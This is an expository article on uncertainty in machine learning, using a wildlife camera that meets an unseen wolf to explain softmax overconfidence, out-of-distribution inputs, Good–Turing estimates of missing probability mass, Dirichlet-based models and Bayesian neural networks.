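# Epistemic AI and probability held back for unexpected events

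## What a standard trained model knows about its own limits

Epistemic artificial intelligence (epistemic AI) is an approach to machine learning in which each prediction comes with a measure of how much information the model lacks. Engineers train most machine-learning models now in use on past data, then deploy them without further changes. These models output only a single set of probabilities, which add up to one over a list of known outcomes and so leave none for an outcome missing from the list. Some proposed remedies reserve probability for "something new". Others train several models and look for disagreement, or replace the single probability of each outcome with a range.

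Suppose the rangers of a forest valley want a wildlife camera to sort its own photographs into deer, fox and badger, the three animals that matter to them. They label a few thousand old photographs, and an engineer trains a neural network on these. The network does well for two years, and then a wolf walks past the camera.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the usual training procedure. The training set holds N photographs x₁ to x_N with their labels y₁ to y_N. A loss function ℓ puts a penalty on each wrong or hesitant prediction, and training looks for the network h with the lowest average penalty on the sample, the empirical risk:

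R_emp(h) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The rangers care about the true risk, which is the expected penalty over all the photographs the camera will ever take. The sample average is a fair estimate of it only if old and new photographs are independent draws from one unchanging source, the training distribution. When the average is low enough, the engineer freezes the network's weights (its internal numbers) and installs it. The standard model is a network of this kind, which is fitted once, then frozen, and outputs a single probability distribution over known outcomes.

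*An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) points out that, under the assumption of one source, the true relation between inputs and outcomes is defined only where the training distribution assigns some probability. Elsewhere, many different functions fit the data equally well, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish between them. The network's output for a wolf therefore depends largely on its architecture and the path training happened to take.

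### The closed class list

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of them all. For scores of 6, 2 and 1,

p(deer) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) = 403.4 / 413.5 ≈ 0.976

| Scores for deer, fox, badger | Deer | Fox | Badger |
|---|---|---|---|
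| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 12, 4, 2 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| 0, −4, −5 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

Doubling the scores keeps the animals in the same order but raises the probability of deer above 0.999. Training tends to raise confidence in the same way. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. In the first row, the loss is about 0.02 if the animal is a deer and about 4.02 if it is a fox. Once the network ranks the right class first on every training photograph, multiplying all the scores by a number above one lowers the average loss further. This pressure towards higher confidence continues unless something counteracts it, such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

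Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 6 from each score leaves its output unchanged, as the last row of the table shows. If the raw scores for the wolf photograph contained a hint that it matched none of the three animals well, such as being uniformly low, softmax would erase that hint.

The network's probabilities must sum to one over the closed class list, the fixed set of outcomes it can predict. If the list contains only deer, fox and badger, "wolf" gets zero probability, and a photograph of a wolf forces the network to divide all the probability among three wrong classes. The most cautious output is a third for each. But that is also the correct output for a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a deer, a fox or a badger, so even the best available output does not distinguish "one of these, impossible to tell which" from "none of these".

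A model can be confident and wrong on familiar material too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that the image classifier EfficientNet got wrong. It labeled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks can become more confident as inputs get stranger. The only nonlinear parts of these networks are ReLU units (which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero), a variant called leaky ReLU, and certain pooling operations. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear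 function of the input plus a constant.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it moves along a ray. There are finitely many regions and each is convex, so the ray eventually stays inside one of them. From there the scores change linearly with α, and the gap between the top score and the runner-up widens without limit. The step from the first row of the table to the second then repeats indefinitely. Formally, for almost every x and every ε > 0, there is an α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at the input αx, and that probability tends to 1 as α goes to infinity.

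The theorem requires that no region of the network give two classes identical linear parts, since the gap between them would then stop growing. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, and it is hard to imagine an ordinary trained network violating it across all the outer regions. The second requirement is more restrictive, because the input must be free to grow without bound. Pixel values in a photograph run from 0 to 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

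They checked how much of the effect remains within the permitted range of pixel values. Starting from random noise, they scaled each image up until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They then forced the scaled images back into the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the training set. Limiting pixel values therefore does not by itself prevent overconfidence, though no forest camera will take such contrived pictures.

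Softmax alone does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, which ends in the same softmax, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data, because every score decays with distance from stored training points. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not fix the problem in a ReLU network, because the gap between scores still grows without limit along the ray.

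The paper also proposes a training remedy. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, on which the network must spread its probability evenly. An inner search looks near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, so that training can lower that confidence too. On CIFAR-10, the average top probability for noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, which is an even spread over ten classes, and the error rate on ordinary test images did not rise. Scaled-up inputs still reached 99.9% confidence, though at a median multiplier of 45.3. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs with different classes, the average top probability was 0.764 both before and after the remedy. This result matters more for the rangers, because a wolf among deer and foxes is much closer to that case than to noise.

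### Randomness and ignorance

A softmax output does not separate two reasons for being unsure. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a deck of cards. In a complete, well-shuffled deck, the chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52, or about 0.019, and watching a thousand draws does not help predict the next. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

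An unknown deck may lack cards, hold duplicates, or combine several packs. Someone asked for the chance of drawing the ace of spades may still say 1/52, for want of anything better, but that figure no longer rests on knowledge of the deck. Suppose this person draws a card, notes it, puts it back and shuffles, 520 times. If 40 of the draws are the ace of spades, the chance is evidently nearer 1/13. The uncertainty about what the deck contains was epistemic, meaning it came from lack of knowledge, and observation reduced it. Once the composition is clear, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric again.

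The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. If a deer and a badger look alike in dark photographs, their classes overlap and more such photographs won't separate them, but adding a heat sensor to the camera may. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which an added feature separates two overlapping classes. They note that a richer input lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to fit and needs more data to do so. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's standpoint, traces the disagreement over what counts as reducible to the older one between frequentists and Bayesians, since reducibility depends on what one counts as knowledge.

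The uncertainty raised by the wolf is epistemic in the dictionary sense, since anyone with a field guide can resolve it, but most methods compute something narrower. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which is about whether training has found the best function in the chosen family, and model uncertainty, which is about whether that family contains a good function at all. Both take the list of outcomes as given. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares the field's vocabulary with that of physicists, finds that machine-learning researchers usually mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. Ten thousand more photographs of deer, foxes and badgers would reduce that uncertainty without making the rangers any better prepared for a wolf. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that if a coin toss could suddenly come out as "invalid"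 under a new rule, it would become difficult, if not impossible, to predict the result or to assess the uncertainty of that prediction.

### Shift, calibration and AUROC

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would never, or hardly ever, have produced. Different kinds of drift from the training set call for different repairs. For example, a network that identifies animals in photos may face changed inputs because snow falls or the rangers buy a camera with a different lens, while the animals stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The correct label is still among those the network can choose, though the network may do badly at finding it.

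Under label shift, the class frequencies change instead. Suppose the training set had as many foxes as deer, and the model gives a blurred photograph a probability of 0.5 for each. A disease then cuts the foxes to a tenth of their old frequency, while the deer are unaffected. If the rangers know this, they can correct the probabilities without retraining the model. They multiply each probability by the ratio of new to old frequency (1 for deer, 0.1 for fox) and rescale, which gives 0.91 for deer and 0.09 for fox.

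That correction cannot work for a new class such as the wolf, because the wolf's probability starts at zero and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero.

Calibration, one of the two main measures researchers use to judge a model's uncertainty, is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated network gives its top class a probability of about 0.9 on each of 1,000 photographs, it should be right on about 900 of them. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. A model's calibration depends on the inputs it is tested on. If 100 photographs of wolves are added to those 1,000 and the network labels each one "deer" at 0.9, it is right on only 900 of 1,100, or 82%, though the network itself has not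 changed.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if the score is one minus the top probability, three photographs of familiar animals might get 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, and two of unfamiliar wolves 0.05 and 0.40. The first wolf scores higher than one of the familiar animals and the second scores higher than all three. The wolf therefore scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 4/6, or 0.67.

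AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A network that labelled every deer "deer" with confidence 0.999 and every wolf "deer" with confidence 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC. It would still misclassify every wolf until someone set a threshold between the two values, very likely without any wolf photographs to guide the choice. Real standard networks fall between chance and perfect ranking. The unmodified CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 against photographs of house numbers using only its softmax confidence as the score, so that confidence does give some warning.

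### Two senses of "epistemic AI"

A European research project called Epistemic AI, or E-pi for short, did much to spread the phrase. The European Union funded it through FET Open, a Horizon 2020 scheme for high-risk research. According to TU Delft's *Epistemic AI*, the project began on 1 March 2021 with around 3 million euros and three partners: Oxford Brookes University, KU Leuven and Delft University of Technology. Fabio Cuzzolin of Oxford Brookes coordinated it. The same page lists a duration of four years, but TU Delft's *E-pi* lists the dates as 2021 to 2026. Oxford Brookes has announced a workshop to mark the project's conclusion.

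The project questioned the assumption that training and test data come from a single source. Its official summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is *Changing how we think about artificial intelligence*. It says that current systems cannot make robust predictions when the process behind the data differs from the one in training, and gives driving in heavy rain as an example. The goal was a new kind of learning with "worst-case guarantees on its predictions". CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the work up to August 2024, partly explains what this means. The researchers assumed that training and test data come from distributions within a convex set (one that also contains every mixture of its members), and derived bounds on the error under that weaker assumption. The guarantee therefore covers only the distributions in the set. If they all describe only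 deer, fox and badger, none of them gives any probability to a wolf, though wide disagreement among them may prompt a ranger to look at the photograph.

The position paper by Manchingal and colleagues, which came out of this project, uses "epistemic AI" narrowly, to mean models that express their ignorance through what they call second-order uncertainty measures. These measures are ranges of probability, sets of probability distributions, or degrees of belief in groups of outcomes such as "deer or fox". Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right, rather than about the outcome. Manchingal and colleagues require such measures because they think a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance. Their definition is slightly narrower than the mathematics requires, since a probability distribution over probabilities is also second-order, and Hüllermeier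 and Waegeman call it that.

In the broad sense, epistemic AI covers any learning method that tries to represent what the model does not know, including methods that the position paper treats as rivals. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, attach a small extra network to a conventional one to estimate its uncertainty, and Manchingal and colleagues place this method among the competitors. Usage inside the project was looser than the position paper suggests. Shariatmadar (2024), in *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI*, groups Bayesian methods, ensembles of several networks and belief-function models together as ways of equipping a learner with uncertainty, and the project's publication list in CORDIS's *Epistemic AI* includes Bayesian and ensemble papers as well as papers on sets of probabilities. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning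 Models Know That They Don’t Know*, cover a still wider range, surveying models that decline to answer or pass a case to a human expert.

The difference between the narrow and broad senses of "epistemic AI" matters when someone claims that it performs better. Manchingal and colleagues report that their second-order models beat Bayesian and ensemble methods on accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. All four of the models they put forward come from the E-pi project, so the people making the comparison have a stake in the result. Even if the result fully holds up, it shows that epistemic AI in the narrow sense beat methods that count as epistemic AI only in the broad sense.

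### Expressing ignorance and continuing to learn

Some models output only a single distribution over known classes, while others can also express ignorance. Models also differ in whether their weights stay fixed after installation or keep changing as new data arrive. Popular accounts often merge these two separate differences when they contrast a rigid model, trained once and never updated, with a flexible one described as aware of its limits.

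The rangers might use two cameras. The first has a plain softmax network, which an engineer retrains every month on newly labelled photographs. The second has a network that outputs a range of probability for each animal and never changes. When the wolf appears, the first network classifies it as a deer with probability 0.976, and it will do the same the next night. If a ranger notices the mistake, adds "wolf" to the class list and labels enough examples, next month's version may get it right. The second network, if its method works as intended, outputs wide ranges, and someone looks at the picture. Because this network never changes, it will output much the same wide ranges even after it has processed many wolves.

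Researchers train most epistemic models, in either sense of the word, on a fixed data set, then freeze and test them. The E-pi project set itself apart from continual learning, the study of models that keep learning throughout their working life. TU Delft lists continual learning among the efforts that remain "firmly rooted in AI's conventional principles" because they don't change how uncertain knowledge is represented. Manchingal and colleagues allow for updating a prediction when new data arrive, but they consider a unified framework for uncertainty modelling and continual learning an entirely open challenge for the whole field of uncertainty quantification, including their own part of it.

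## Reserving probability for outcomes not yet seen

A network whose class list omits wolves gives them zero probability. The simplest fix is to add an "other" class and reserve some probability for it. Statisticians have long studied how much to reserve by asking how likely the next observation, after n observations, is to be of a kind not yet seen. They can estimate this from counts of how often each kind has appeared, without a neural network.

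Suppose a ranger reviews the last 100 sightings and records the species of every animal, including species the rangers never asked the camera to sort. The log has 60 deer, 25 foxes, 9 badgers, and one each of boar, hare, lynx, marten, otter and squirrel, but no wolves. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all the species absent from such a log.

The obvious method divides each count by the total, 100. This gives deer a probability of 0.60 and leaves zero for the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes not yet seen. This is the zero-frequency problem. If an event assigned probability zero does happen, the cross-entropy loss is infinite. The problem arises constantly in programs that score a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its word sequences, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. New sentences often contain sequences that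 were not in the training text, as Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*.

A count of zero in a small sample is weak evidence that an outcome is impossible. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, describes a New Zealand health report that sorted cancers into 75 types. It recorded 58 new cases in a year among Maori females under 30, covering only 37 of the types. The absence of the other 38 does not show that this group cannot get them.

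If wolves make up a share p of all sightings, the chance that 100 independent sightings include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03, so if the log contains no wolves, we cannot rule out at the 95% level that they make up 3% of sightings. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n for n sightings, and it applies to a species chosen before looking at the log. Painsky proves a bound for the most common of the absent species, whichever that is, and for 100 sightings this bound is about 0.057.

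### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary sighting to every category. With k categories, a species seen c times in n sightings gets probability (c + 1)/(n + k). The log has nine species, and "other" makes ten categories. "Other" therefore gets 1/110, or about 0.009, and deer get 61/110, or about 0.555. Painsky traces the rule to Laplace's question of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far.

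The answer depends on how finely the ranger divides the list. If the ranger replaces "other" with 50 named species from a field guide, k becomes 59 and those species together get 50/159, or 0.31, though nothing in the valley has changed. Painsky notes that such rules perform poorly when the list is long compared with the sample, and require a known k.

Laplace's rule also ignores how many species have appeared only once. In the log, most of the nine have, which suggests that others are still to come. If all nine had appeared ten times or more, a tenth species would be a real surprise, but the rule would still reserve the same 1/110 for it.

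### Why singletons estimate the missing mass

The Good–Turing estimator uses that clue. If N₁ is the number of singletons, the species that appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is

M̂ = N₁ / n

which is 6/100 for this log. Alan Turing devised the formula while working on the Enigma cipher, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, Turing had a simple demonstration of why it works, but Good later forgot the details. Theorists have since used the missing mass to bound how often language models state falsehoods.

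One way to understand the formula is to remove each of the 100 sightings in turn and check whether its species still appears among the other 99. Removing one deer leaves 59 others, but removing the only lynx leaves none, so the lynx would have been a new species to a ranger who had only the other 99 sightings. The same is true of exactly six of the 100 sightings, so 6/100 is a fair estimate of how often the hundredth sighting brings a new species.

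The algebra agrees. A species with probability p appears exactly once in n sightings with probability n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all species and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimator:

E[N₁/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The right-hand side is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 sightings, because each species is absent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ and, if absent, contributes its probability p to the missing mass. So the Good–Turing estimate is exactly right on average for a log that is one sighting shorter. For the full log, it is too high on average by at most 1/n.

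An extension of the formula estimates the total probability of the species that appeared exactly r times as (r + 1)·Nᵣ₊₁/n. It fails badly here because no species appeared exactly twice, so the six singletons together get zero, while species that nobody has photographed get 6%. Practitioners smooth the counts to avoid such results. A simpler fix is to keep the 6% for unseen species and multiply every raw frequency by 0.94, which gives deer 0.564 and each singleton 0.0094.

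### How far off the estimate can be

Six singletons are not many to build on. Chang and colleagues compare several approximate confidence intervals for the missing mass. For this log their rule of thumb selects

M̂ ± 1.96 · √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

where N₂ is the number of species that appeared twice. The result is 0.06 ± 0.048, so the missing mass could plausibly be anything from about 1% to 11%. An alternative interval, designed for logs with few singletons, runs from 2% to 13%.

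These intervals rest on large-sample approximations. Bounds that hold for every distribution are much weaker at this size. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, quote one that McAllester and Schapire proved in 2000. With probability above 1 − δ, the error is at most

2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) · (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ))

For 100 sightings and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 5.3, which is useless because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a million sightings would only guarantee an error below 0.105.

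The average squared error is a more useful measure. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large n its worst case lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, and *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves that the lower figure is correct. At n = 100, the worst case is a valley with about 117 equally common species, where the typical error is about 0.078. Estimation is much easier in the rangers' valley, where deer dominate. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no estimator can have a worst case below about 0.25/n, which is a typical error of 0.05 at n = 100. A better formula therefore could not reduce Good–Turing's worst-case typical error by much more than a third.

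Outside knowledge helps a little. If the ranger is sure that at most 50 species could ever turn up, Skorski's formula lowers the worst typical error from 0.078 to about 0.063.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, try to correct for the small number of singletons by moving the estimate towards 0.5, more strongly when singletons make up more of the sample. In their worked example, 15 answers from a language model to the same question fall into six meanings, three of which appear once. Good–Turing gives 0.200, the corrected estimate is 0.204, and the value they built into the example is 0.210. With their settings, the rangers' 0.060 would rise to 0.064 at most, a tiny increase compared with an interval from 1% to 11%. On their synthetic distributions, the corrected estimator roughly matched plain Good–Turing. Using 0.5 as the neutral value is also a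 convention, since there is no evidence for it in the log.

### Very rare events

All these errors are absolute. An absolute error of 0.001 hardly matters when the missing mass is 0.06, but when the missing mass is 0.0001, the estimate may be eleven times the true value. In *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, Favaro and Naulet (2023) point out that even always estimating zero gives a small absolute error in large samples, because the missing mass shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They therefore use the relative error, |M̂/M − 1|, where M̂ is the estimate and M is the true missing mass.

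No estimator of the probability of unseen outcomes has a small relative error for every distribution. Favaro and Naulet prove that for any estimator, any sample size of two or more and any error level below 100%, there is a distribution for which the relative error exceeds that level with probability as close to one as desired. For example, a log of 100 animal sightings in a valley might contain only deer. Other animals could account for one sighting in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, and in either case the log would almost always look the same. Any positive estimate based on this log would therefore be far too high for some valley, and an estimate of zero would have a relative error of 100%.

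Mossel and Ohannessian prove that more data need not solve this, even though the rare animals in any particular valley do eventually turn up. In their construction, species beyond the most common come in pairs, and each pair is half as common as the one before. One member of each pair has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, but there is no way to know in advance which is which.

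Suppose a sample contains every species down to the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond it. The missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen species, then consists of the second member plus all the later pairs, which together have the same probability as this pair. In units of that probability, the missing mass is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 if the second member is the common one and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 if it is the rare one. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimator gives the same estimate, but the true values differ by a ratio of 7 to 5. However large the sample grows, there are larger sizes at which this happens with a probability above a fixed positive floor, so the relative error never converges to zero. The floor in the proof is only about 2 in 10,000, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to raise it. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does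 not show that large errors are common.

Good–Turing does much better on the same kind of distribution when judged by the absolute standard. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) tested it on a geometric distribution, in which each species is rarer than the last by a constant factor, and found that it tracked the true missing mass closely over 100 trials.

Good–Turing's relative error also approaches zero as sightings accumulate, provided that rare species thin out slowly enough. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) studies power laws, in which the j-th most common species has a probability proportional to j^(−1/a) for some a between 0 and 1. After n sightings, Good–Turing's relative error shrinks like n^(−a/2), and no estimator can be faster on all such distributions. With a = 0.5, halving the error takes sixteen times as many sightings.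 If the ranger instead knew that the species followed a geometric distribution exactly, the ranger could learn the missing mass by estimating that distribution's one parameter.

Both routes depend on an assumption about species that nobody has seen. The ranger can estimate from the log that roughly 6% of sightings will be of new species. But the ranger cannot use the log to distinguish an animal that appears once in ten thousand sightings from one that appears once in ten million without already knowing something about how rarity is distributed.

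### Probability assigned and probability left uncommitted

The Chinese restaurant process is a full probability model that reserves probability for outcomes not yet seen. It is named after an imagined restaurant with unlimited tables, where each customer represents a sighting and each table a species. After n customers, the next one joins a table of k people with probability k/(n + α), or starts a new table with probability α/(n + α). With α = 2 and 100 sightings, 60 of them deer, the next sighting is a new species with probability 2/102, or about 0.020, and a deer with probability 60/102, or about 0.588.

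This reserve depends only on n and α, so a log of 100 deer would also yield 2/102. The log gives some reason to doubt this reserve. With α = 2, the process produces about two singletons in 100 sightings on average, and the chance of six or more is only about 2%. The process corresponds to a prior called the Dirichlet process, under which the probabilities of rare species decrease approximately exponentially. Ayed and colleagues show that no estimator is consistent in relative error for all distributions of this kind.

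A two-parameter version allows for more rare species. Its reserve is (α + dK)/(n + α), where K is the number of species so far and d lies between 0 and 1. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) shows that when rare species thin out slowly, N₁/K is a consistent estimate of the parameter that describes how slowly. Setting d to this value, 6/9, and α to zero gives a reserve of 6/100, the same as the Good–Turing estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian describe a similar convergence in language modelling, where researchers moved from the Dirichlet prior to the two-parameter one and arrived at calculations close to Good–Turing.

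Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, gives each event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. It treats a log of 100 sightings, 60 of them deer, as if it contained s more whose species nobody recorded. The probability of deer is lowest, at 60/(100 + s), if none of the extra sightings was a deer, and highest, at (60 + s)/(100 + s), if all of them were. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) derives these limits from a set of Dirichlet priors that have the same total weight s but distribute it differently over the categories. With s = 2, the probability of deer is between 60/102 and 62/102, and that of an unseen species is between 0 and 2/102.

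| Method | Deer | All species absent from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0.600 | 0 |
| Laplace's rule with one "other" class | 0.555 | 0.009 |
| Good–Turing, other frequencies scaled down | 0.564 | 0.060 |
| Chinese restaurant process, α = 2 | 0.588 | 0.020 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.588 to 0.608 | 0 to 0.020 |

The figure 2/102 appears in both of the last two rows with different meanings. In the Chinese restaurant process, it is the exact probability of a new species, so a ranger who accepts the model should take any bet on one at odds better than 50 to 1. In the imprecise Dirichlet model, 2/102 is uncommitted probability, which may belong entirely to deer, entirely to a new species, or to both in any proportion. A ranger who accepts this model can reasonably refuse both sides of a bet on a new species at 80 to 1.

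A classifier with a fixed list of classes can reserve probability for something unlisted, such as a wolf, only if the list includes "other". This also applies to belief functions, which can record uncommitted probability as mass on the whole list, because that mass still covers only the classes on the list.

A single probability assigned to unseen outcomes also does not show how much evidence supports it. The Good–Turing estimate is 0.06 whether six outcomes appeared exactly once in 100 sightings or 6,000 did in 100,000, though the larger sample would justify far more confidence.

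### Choosing α and s

The number of species in a log can help in choosing α. In the Chinese restaurant process, the expected number of species after n sightings is the sum of α/(α + i) for i from 0 to n − 1. With α = 2 and n = 100, this is about 8.4, which is close to the nine species in the log, and α = 2.2 would match them. By this measure α = 2 is sensible, although it predicts too few singletons.

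The constant s sets how quickly the lower and upper probabilities converge as data accumulate. After n sightings, the width of every range is s/(n + s), so with s = 2 it falls from 0.167 at n = 10 to 0.020 at n = 100. Walley suggested values no greater than 2. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) argues that s = 2 gives zero counts too much influence, pulling the estimated probabilities of events that have not yet happened much too close to zero, and it favours an interval of values for s.

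The rangers' log supports this objection. The model's upper limit for all absent species together is 2/102, only a third of the Good–Turing estimate, so a range that looks cautious can still be too narrow. Raising the limit to 6% would require an s of about 6.4. The model does improve on Laplace's rule in one respect, because splitting "other" into 50 named species leaves the total weight s, and therefore the range for deer, unchanged. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) offers an alternative based on belief functions that also has this kind of invariance.

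Reserving too much probability also increases the loss, because it leaves less for the animals that do appear. If the true missing mass is 6%, Laplace's reserve of 0.9% adds 0.064 to the average cross-entropy loss per sighting compared with the correct reserve, the Chinese restaurant process's 2% adds 0.028, and a reserve of 30% adds 0.18. A reserve of zero is still the worst choice, since the first new species makes the loss infinite, but a very large reserve can do more harm than one that is several times too small.

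Too much uncommitted probability makes a model uninformative. For a log with 60 deer and 25 foxes, once s reaches 35, the upper probability of fox is at least as high as the lower probability of deer, so the model no longer supports the conclusion that deer are more common.

### One unchanging valley

All five methods treat the sightings as independent draws from one fixed distribution. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge that independence may seem unrealistic for species and words, but defend it as a simple case to build on.

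Small departures from the method's assumptions can ruin the estimate. If the camera takes two frames on every visit and the ranger logs each frame separately, the log has 200 entries and no singletons. Good–Turing then returns zero, even though the valley and its animals are the same. Misidentification can raise the estimate instead. A single blurred deer logged as an unfamiliar animal adds a false singleton and raises the estimate from 6% to 7%. *NOVA* (2026), which studies how AI systems generate new knowledge, describes a similar problem. Good–Turing counts invalid novelties along with valid ones, so it gives only an upper bound on the valid ones.

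A change in the source is more serious. Suppose the true missing mass was 6% and a wolf pack then moves into the valley and accounts for 5% of later sightings. The chance that the next animal belongs to a species absent from the log becomes 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05, or about 10.7%. Good–Turing still gives 6%, and no calculation on the old log could correct this, because the log was recorded before the wolves arrived.

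New sightings only partly correct this. The first wolf sighting raises the number of singletons to seven and the estimate to 7/101. After the second, the wolf is no longer a singleton, and the estimate drops to 6/102, slightly below the original 6/100. The log now includes wolves, but the estimate does not reflect the change in the valley or the possibility of other newcomers. Using only the latest 20 sightings would make the log more current but the estimate much less certain.

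The 6% therefore covers only animals that were already in the valley but that the camera had not recorded. Arrivals from outside are closer to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, or to the "catch-all" hypothesis that philosophers use for possibilities nobody has thought of.

Even in a stable valley, the reserve is set before anyone looks at the next sighting, so it is 6% whether the photograph is a sharp picture of a deer or a picture of a wolf. A model has to use what is in the photograph to raise the figure for the wolf and lower it for the deer.

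## Bayesian neural networks and distributions over models

An engineer can make a model's uncertainty depend on the photograph by keeping many networks that all fit the old photographs and checking whether they agree about the new one. Bayesian statistics makes this idea precise by assigning a probability to every possible network and updating these probabilities as data arrive. A coin is a simple example of the calculation because the only unknown number is its probability of landing heads.

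### Learning about a coin

Let θ be the chance that a certain coin lands heads. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. This starting belief is the prior, here the flat density p(θ) = 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses for a given θ, which for h heads and t tails is θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

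p(θ | data) = θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ p(θ) / ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ p(θ) dθ

The result is the posterior, the belief about θ after the tosses. Averaging over the posterior gives the predictive distribution for the next toss:

p(heads | data) = ∫ θ p(θ | data) dθ = (h + 1)/(h + t + 2)

This is Laplace's rule again, with two categories. Before any toss, it gives heads a probability of 1/2. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it gives 501/1002 = 1/2. The beliefs behind these two predictions are very different, since the variance of θ falls from 0.083 to 0.00025.

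The difference matters once more than one toss is involved. Seeing one head would raise the predicted probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.667 for the untested coin, but only to 0.5005 for the tested one. The chance of two heads in a row is therefore 1/3 for the untested coin and almost exactly 1/4 for the tested one.

The posterior over θ, a second-order distribution, represents the ignorance, but the average prediction does not. Manchingal and colleagues object to Bayesian averaging partly for this reason. The posterior still contains the information, however, so a system loses it only if it outputs only the average.

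### From one number to millions of weights

A Bayesian neural network puts the network's weights w in the place of θ. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. For training data D, which consist of photographs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the posterior is

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

and the prediction for a new photograph x averages over all weight settings, or in practice over S of them drawn from the posterior:

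p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/S) · Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

Standard training with weight decay can also be described in Bayesian terms. It looks for the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and discards the rest of the distribution.

Every network in the posterior for the rangers' camera has the same three outputs, for deer, foxes and badgers, and none for a wolf. The rangers can only hope that networks which agree about those three animals will disagree about the wolf, with some classifying it as a deer and others as a fox.

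### Splitting the uncertainty in two

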